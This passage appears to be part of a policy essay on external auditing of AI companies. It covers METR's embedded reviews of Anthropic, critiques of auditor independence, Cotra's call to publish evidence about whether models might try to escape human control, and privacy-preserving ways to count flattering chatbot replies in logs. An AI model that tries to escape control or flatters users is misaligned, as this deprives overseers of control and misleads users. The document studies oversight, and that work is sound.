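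METR's freedom to publish has also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can't block publication but can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Readers will therefore at least know if something important is missing.

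METR's reviews can also change what Anthropic publishes. After reviewing the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with it.

The remaining weakness is that Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. METR also worked from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

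Gyges is right about authority but draws too strong a conclusion. An evaluator without power over a company can still tell the public something the company would prefer to leave out, as METR did about Anthropic's monitoring. It is harder to say what happens after a really damaging report, and no published review has tested that yet.

Embedded auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Anthropic says it encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who had dealt with METR there, and the dispute over why may make its staff more guarded with the evaluators it now hosts.

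Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence rather than ask the public to rely on an auditor's private judgment. Persuasion would be easier to measure, because randomised experiments can already show whether a chatbot changes opinions. People disagree about which changes are harmful, and publishing the results would let readers judge for themselves.

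### Letting auditors study private conversations

Company staff may already read what users tell a chatbot about an illness. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five companies reserve the right to have humans review conversations. They also share data with outside vendors, and users usually can't find out which vendors see their chats. Users may reasonably object to auditors adding to this intrusion, which is a reason to limit what auditors see. But the objection hardly justifies excluding auditors while vendors have access.

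Stronger privacy protections could make audits harder. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, with strict limits on storage and human review. It would protect people in distress from curious employees, but it could also keep auditors from seeing the conversations in which a chatbot is most likely to do serious harm.

Limits on how long companies keep chats can also bias an audit. One of the five services keeps chats for five years if users agree to let the company train on them, but for only 30 days if they don't. An auditor looking for a change over a year would have year-long records only from users who agreed, and those users may differ from the rest.

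Auditors can do a lot without reading anyone's chats. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors develop their tests on mock versions of a model and its data, then submit them to run on the real ones. They meant it to protect the company's secrets, but it could also protect users' privacy. An auditor could write a classifier for flattery, try it out on invented conversations, then submit it to count flattering replies in the real logs. Only the totals would leave the company, and those for small groups would be withheld so that nobody could use them to identify a person.

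The auditor would need to choose the sample and watch the test run, or the company could supply only conversations in which the chatbot behaved well. Someone would also have to read a few hundred real chats to check the classifier, since automatic classifiers often misjudge flattery. For the most sensitive work, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work in a secure research environment at the company's facilities and not be able to take the data away. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, like those for financial auditors, would add legal penalties for leaks.

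A secure room would protect the data but would not supply the missing evidence about what users believe after they close the app. An auditor would need the power to add survey questions to a company's A/B tests, with users' consent, to collect that evidence. None of the four arrangements gives auditors that power, although researchers with access under Article 40 could ask for the results of tests that a covered company had already run.
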